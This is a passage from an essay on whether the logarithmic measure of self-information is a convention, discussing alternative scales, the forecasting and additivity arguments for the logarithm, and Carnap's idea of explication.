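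The scale 1/p does the same for information. A coin toss gets 2, a roll of a die gets 6, and both together get 12. A certain event gets 1 instead of 0. Changing the unit of self-information corresponds to raising 1/p to a power, and powers such as 1/p² and 1/√p also multiply over independent events. If self-information is conventional in this sense, so is length, and few people would call measurements of length arbitrary.

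The translation has to be complete, however. Take the draw with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The ordinary average of 1/p, weighted by probability, is 3, and it would be 3 for any three possible outcomes, however lopsided the probabilities. To recover what entropy measures, one needs the weighted geometric mean:

2^(1/2) × 3^(1/3) × 6^(1/6) ≈ 2.75

This equals 2^1.459, where 1.459 bits is the entropy of the draw. Switching to 1/p while still taking ordinary averages changes the theory as well as the notation.

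The philosopher Brian Ellis went further, according to *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* (1993), a dissertation that argues against him. He held that only convenience and simplicity prevent us from combining quantities such as length in other ways. We could combine two rods by placing them at right angles and measuring the distance between their free ends. Rods of 3 and 4 metres would then make 5 metres, and the squares of the lengths would add (9 + 16 = 25). The dissertation replies that, on certain theories of measurement, each quantity can have only one combining operation, because this operation distinguishes it from other quantities. On such a theory, the right-angled scale would measure something other than length.

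This distinction helps in comparing self-information with its rivals. The scale 1/p still combines independent events by their joint occurrence and changes only the arithmetic, so it expresses the same quantity in another notation. The content measure 1 − p can also serve as a notation for single events, since it determines p. But its defenders want ordinary addition to apply to a different combination, namely events of which at least one must occur. This is like placing the rods at right angles. If the dissertation's argument is right, content and self-information are different quantities, and choosing between them involves more than choosing a scale.

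In one respect, the case for convention is stronger for information than for length. People could compare rods and lay them end to end before they had numbers for lengths. Self-information starts from a probability, which is already a number with rules for adding and multiplying, and taking its logarithm adds no new fact about the event.

### How independent the routes are

Some argue that the logarithm can't be an arbitrary convention because so many arguments lead to it. Balsubramani collects such arguments in an appendix on "convergent evidence" for the logarithm, which covers averages, entropy axioms, forecasting, betting and hypothesis testing. Their agreement is evidence against convention only if they don't share the assumption in dispute, and many of them do.

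Shannon's, Rényi's and Balsubramani's axioms all lead to some version of Cauchy's equation because each set requires some quantity to add over independent experiments. According to the appendix, this is true of the entropy axioms, and a well-known derivation of relative entropy from axioms for revising probabilities also includes a requirement on independent systems that is a special case of additivity. These results support the claim that additivity leads to the logarithm more than they support additivity itself.

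Coding, betting and large deviations give more independent support for the logarithm, since nobody has to postulate that information adds. Digits add because a sender has to send each one, and wealth multiplies because a gambler reinvests. Still, all three start from repeated independent trials, whose probabilities multiply, and concern a total or a rate per trial, so a logarithm is almost bound to appear.

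The argument from forecasts instead requires only that honest forecasts get the best expected score and that the score depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Under these requirements, replacing the logarithm with 1/q, where q is the stated probability, changes more than the notation. Suppose an employer charges a penalty of 1/q, and a forecaster believes that sun, cloud and rain have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Her expected penalty is lowest when she states probabilities proportional to the square roots of these, about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, so she benefits from appearing less confident than she is. With a logarithmic penalty, her expected penalty is lowest when she states the probabilities she believes.

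It is instructive to see where this argument meets the one from additivity. If f is additive and smooth, reducing a probability p by a small proportion ε changes the information by

f(p(1 − ε)) − f(p) = f(1 − ε)

which does not depend on p. The probability itself has changed by pε, so the slope f′(p) multiplied by p must be the same at every probability. That is also the equation for an honest local score. In the additive argument the factor p is there because the reduction is proportional. In the forecasting argument it is there because the forecaster weights each score by the probability of receiving it. Two different requirements lead to one equation, and this seems to me the best evidence that the logarithm reflects more than a liking for sums.

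Which quantity to call "information" is still a matter of convention. The employer could call 1/q the information and charge its logarithm, and no theorem about payments rules out that use of the word. But the employer would then have to take the logarithm of the "information" to set the payments, and the engineer would have to do the same for the codes.

### Explication

Some definitions fall between a discovery and a stipulation. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap called this kind of definition explication, the replacement of a vague everyday concept with an exact one for a particular purpose. An explication can be better or worse, but not true or false. Carnap judged it by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness in producing general laws or theorems, and its simplicity, which he considered the least important.

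Temperature was one of his examples of an exact concept that replaced a vague one, warmth. The feeling of warmth doesn't determine a numerical scale. Many scales would put bodies in the same order, but some are better than others. On the absolute scale, as Landsman recounts, the greatest possible efficiency of an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂ is 1 − T₂/T₁, so an engine working between 400 and 300 kelvins can turn at most a quarter of the heat into work. The same law could be written in terms of the logarithm of temperature, but the formula would need an exponential.

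Self-information is a good explication of how much an observer learns from an event because it is exact, simple and unusually fruitful. It matches the everyday idea less closely. It assigns more information to rare events than to common ones, as the everyday idea does, but it assigns none to a mathematical discovery, and it gives 20 heads in a row the same value as any particular mixed sequence of 20 fair coin tosses. Carnap would have accepted some differences, since an exact concept can't match a vague one everywhere.

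On this view, the axioms list the ways the new concept should resemble the old one, and the proof shows that only the logarithm does so in every way. Shannon's reasons concern fruitfulness and simplicity. The proof and Shannon's reasons belong in the same assessment, which is close to Rényi's idea that each approach should control the other.

Explication can also replace one everyday word with several exact concepts, so Carnap and Bar-Hillel could keep both content and self-information. A theory of information in Jane Austen's sense would explicate a different concept.
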